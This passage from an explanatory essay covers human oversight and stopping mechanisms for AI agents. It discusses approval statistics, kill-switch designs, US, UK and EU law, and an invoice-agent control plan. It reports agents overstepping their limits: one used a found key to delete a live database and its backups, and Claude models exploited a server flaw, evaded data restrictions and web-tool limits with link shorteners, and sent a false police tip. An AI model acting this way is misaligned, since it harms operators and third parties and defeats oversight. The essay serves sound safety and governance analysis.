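By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks before it runs a command or changes a file, so the user is in the loop. Users can turn these requests off, which puts them on the loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how this changes as people gain experience. Blockchain News reports the main results:

| | New users | Users with about 750 sessions |
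|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work an agent does before it stops. The longest turns grew between late September 2025 and early January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Users who stop approving actions have abdicated control only if they can no longer notice a problem and stop the agent in time. They arguably still can. If they had stopped paying attention, they would interrupt the agent less often, but they interrupt it nearly twice as often. The check they gave up was also fairly weak. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of requests. That could mean that most requests are harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people get "approval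 fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve.

However, the two interruption rates aren't directly comparable. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it when the agent asks, while someone who has turned the requests off can only interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals. As with the hospital's overrides, a higher rate could also mean that the agent was making more mistakes, perhaps because people gave it harder work. The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they do let ten turns out of eleven run without interruption.

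The experienced users also used the agent unusually often. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have trusted the agent more from the start. Trust can also become over-trust, in which people stop checking a system because it has done well so far. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes this among about 30 general ways to lose control.

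Switching to monitoring makes sense when mistakes unfold slowly or are easy to reverse. A programmer who saves every version of a file can let an agent work for 45 minutes and then undo whatever it got wrong. The switch becomes abdication when the agent can do lasting damage before the user can react. According to jc-aiwiki, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often come back to finished work. The interruption rates don't show how many harmful actions users stopped in time. An employer could measure this for its own staff by planting harmless faults, as airports do.

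### When the stop came too late

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as the startup PocketOS and the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus. During a routine task, the agent came across an access key in the company's code and used it to reach the live database, which it deleted along with the backups.

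The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too fast for anyone to intervene. PocketOS could have prevented it by keeping the key out of the agent's reach, and could have recovered more easily if the backups had been out of reach too. Having a minute or two to intervene doesn't help much either. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* concerns an allegation that Claude Code erased a developer's work. That is about 470 files a second, so a developer who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700.

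Other incidents went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- They got round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee.
- They used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool.

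Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to generate example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the tip mentioned "someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police then discovered that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's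 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The spam filter kept the harm small, not Anthropic's monitoring. Faster monitoring would have let Anthropic warn the police sooner, but sending a form takes only a moment, so only a block set up beforehand could have prevented the submission. The agent submitted forms by default. Making it stop by default before sending anything to a stranger would have done little to disrupt the exercise, since the tasks were only examples. Anthropic has since restricted some types of internet access during testing.

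### What a kill switch would consist of

Incidents like these have led to calls for an AI kill switch. In practice this would be several mechanisms, each of which stops more than the one before:

| Level | How it stops an agent | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Software blocks an action, ends the task or takes away the agent's keys | Programs and payments the agent has already started |
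| Account | The company that runs the model cuts off a user or a pattern of use | Other accounts, including any new ones the user opens |
| Data centre | Staff stop the model for everyone, or cut the servers' power or network connection | Copies in other data centres |
| Chip | The chip stops working unless it keeps receiving a signal | Older chips without this feature |

Anthropic already uses a switch that stops individual agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the delay that made monitoring too slow to help in the PocketOS case, but only for behaviour the software recognises. It would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, because that agent was supposed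 to be using the web.

The most ambitious of these ideas is a keep-alive signal for chips. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, that each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop if none came. A broken connection would then turn the chip off, whereas with an ordinary kill switch it would leave the chip running. Scatterable mines use the same principle when they go dead after their battery runs down.

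A keep-alive signal would also cause unnecessary stops. At one message a minute, each chip would need 525,600 messages a year. If one message in a million went missing, a single chip would stop about once every two years, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about six stops an hour. Designers could let a chip miss a few messages before it stops, but each additional missed message allowed could let a dangerous system run for another minute.

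That tolerance wouldn't help for long if the sender failed. Every chip would then stop at about the same time, as German solar panels would have done at 50.2 hertz. An attacker who took over the sender could shut down a country's data centres, and one who forged the signal could keep a dangerous system running. Having several independent senders would reduce the risk of a shutdown but increase the risk of forgery, if a message from any one of them were enough to keep the chips running.

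### Would anyone use it?

The case for a kill switch is strongest when the switch is local to the agent. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local switch is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. They take little effort to prepare, and Yue's run to her computer shows what can happen when the only quick way to stop an agent is through the agent itself.

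Vermeer thinks that doing this worldwide would be almost impossible. RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) gives an example from Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. If someone used AI to spread a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, defenders would have to interrupt every copy at once. Sienicki and Sienicki's first condition for intervention, that people can locate the process, would be very hard to meet.

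Vermeer also doubts that companies would use a switch they already had, because shutting a system down costs them money and helps their competitors. The hospital had the same problem in its tenth year. Papernot expects it to get worse as people automate more of daily life, since cutting off the computing power would also stop legitimate work. Both points are good reasons to build narrow switches, because a company will suspend one account much more readily than its whole service.

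Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He thinks a switch won't work without policies that settle in advance how a company will respond. Knight, for example, had no procedure for disconnecting its router. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls a single switch a "reductive" way to think about so many interconnected technologies. That is a fair objection to a switch for AI in general, but a company that wants to stop its own agent has a much smaller problem.

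Kahana, Baker and Bill Gates all want better monitoring. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Gates called the kill switch debate a sign of "how nontechnical various people are", because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown. But operators can fail to stop an agent long before it is that capable. Gates has a better argument for putting monitoring ahead of a kill switch, since improving how operators notice or diagnose problems usually helps more than improving the switch.

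### What the law requires

No US federal law requires a kill switch for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had breached Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in January; otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

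The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill, would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step after certain incidents, including interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company could appeal an order but would have to obey it in the meantime.

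The bill would establish who can order a stop, which Compound's developers had failed to decide for emergencies. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. These measures would make a stop less disruptive and so easier to order.

However, it excludes incidents in structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so a similar deadline wouldn't have shortened the two months Anthropic went without noticing the Philadelphia tip. The text also doesn't require stop drills.

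The fines may also be too small for the largest companies. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. The owner of a system that brings in more than that would lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the system down. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, which might matter more.

The Senate has not passed a similar bill. On 16 September, Republican Rand Paul blocked a proposal by fellow Republican John Kennedy (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Kennedy had asked the Senate to approve it unanimously, so one objection was enough. Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*). Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act,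 would have the federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents, identifying who runs them and revoking their access. That would make it easier to find an agent that needs to be stopped.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. A British switch would have had limited reach, because a model can serve British users from data centres abroad.

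The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, avoid relying too much on their output, override it when needed and stop the systems safely. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. An agent that only pays a company's bills would normally fall outside the high-risk category, so its operator has to decide what oversight it needs.

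### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On a normal day the agent reads 60 invoices, averaging $1,500 each, matches them to orders and sends the payments through the firm's bank. It can send a payment every ten seconds, or $9,000 a minute. The firm could bear a loss of $45,000, so the time to harm is five minutes. In a drill, staff take 40 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. By then it could have sent $360,000, if the account held that much.

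The firm goes through the same steps as any other operator:

| Step | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Decide what to delegate | The agent pays known suppliers whose invoices match an order. A person approves new suppliers and changes of bank details. |
| Make sure a stop can come in time | The bank holds every payment for two hours, three times as long as staff need. It also rejects anything beyond $100,000 a day. |
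| Set the default | If anything fails, payments wait. Suppliers allow 30 days, so a short delay costs nothing. The agent's permission to pay expires every Friday unless the finance manager renews it. |
| Keep separate access | The limits are in the bank's settings, which the agent can't change. The manager can cut off the agent from a phone, without using the firm's network or email. |
| Keep a fallback | Two clerks can pay the 30 most urgent invoices a day by hand, from a list they download each morning. |
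| Keep people able to take over | Every Monday each clerk works through ten invoices before seeing the agent's answers. |
| Check that people notice faults | The manager adds ten false invoices a month and counts how many the clerks catch. The bank blocks payment to the account numbers on them. |
| Test the stop | Once a quarter the manager stages a harmless fault without warning. The clerks stop the agent, and the manager confirms it from the bank's records. |
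| Watch for entrenchment | Each January the manager estimates what a week without the agent would cost. |

These measures work well against a sudden fault but not against a slow one. If the agent overpaid every supplier by 3%, the firm would lose $2,700 a day without coming near the bank's limit, and its losses would reach $45,000 in 17 working days. The clerks should therefore compare payments with the original orders every week, which would limit the loss to about $13,500. They need to use the firm's own order records because the agent's summary could repeat the same mistake.
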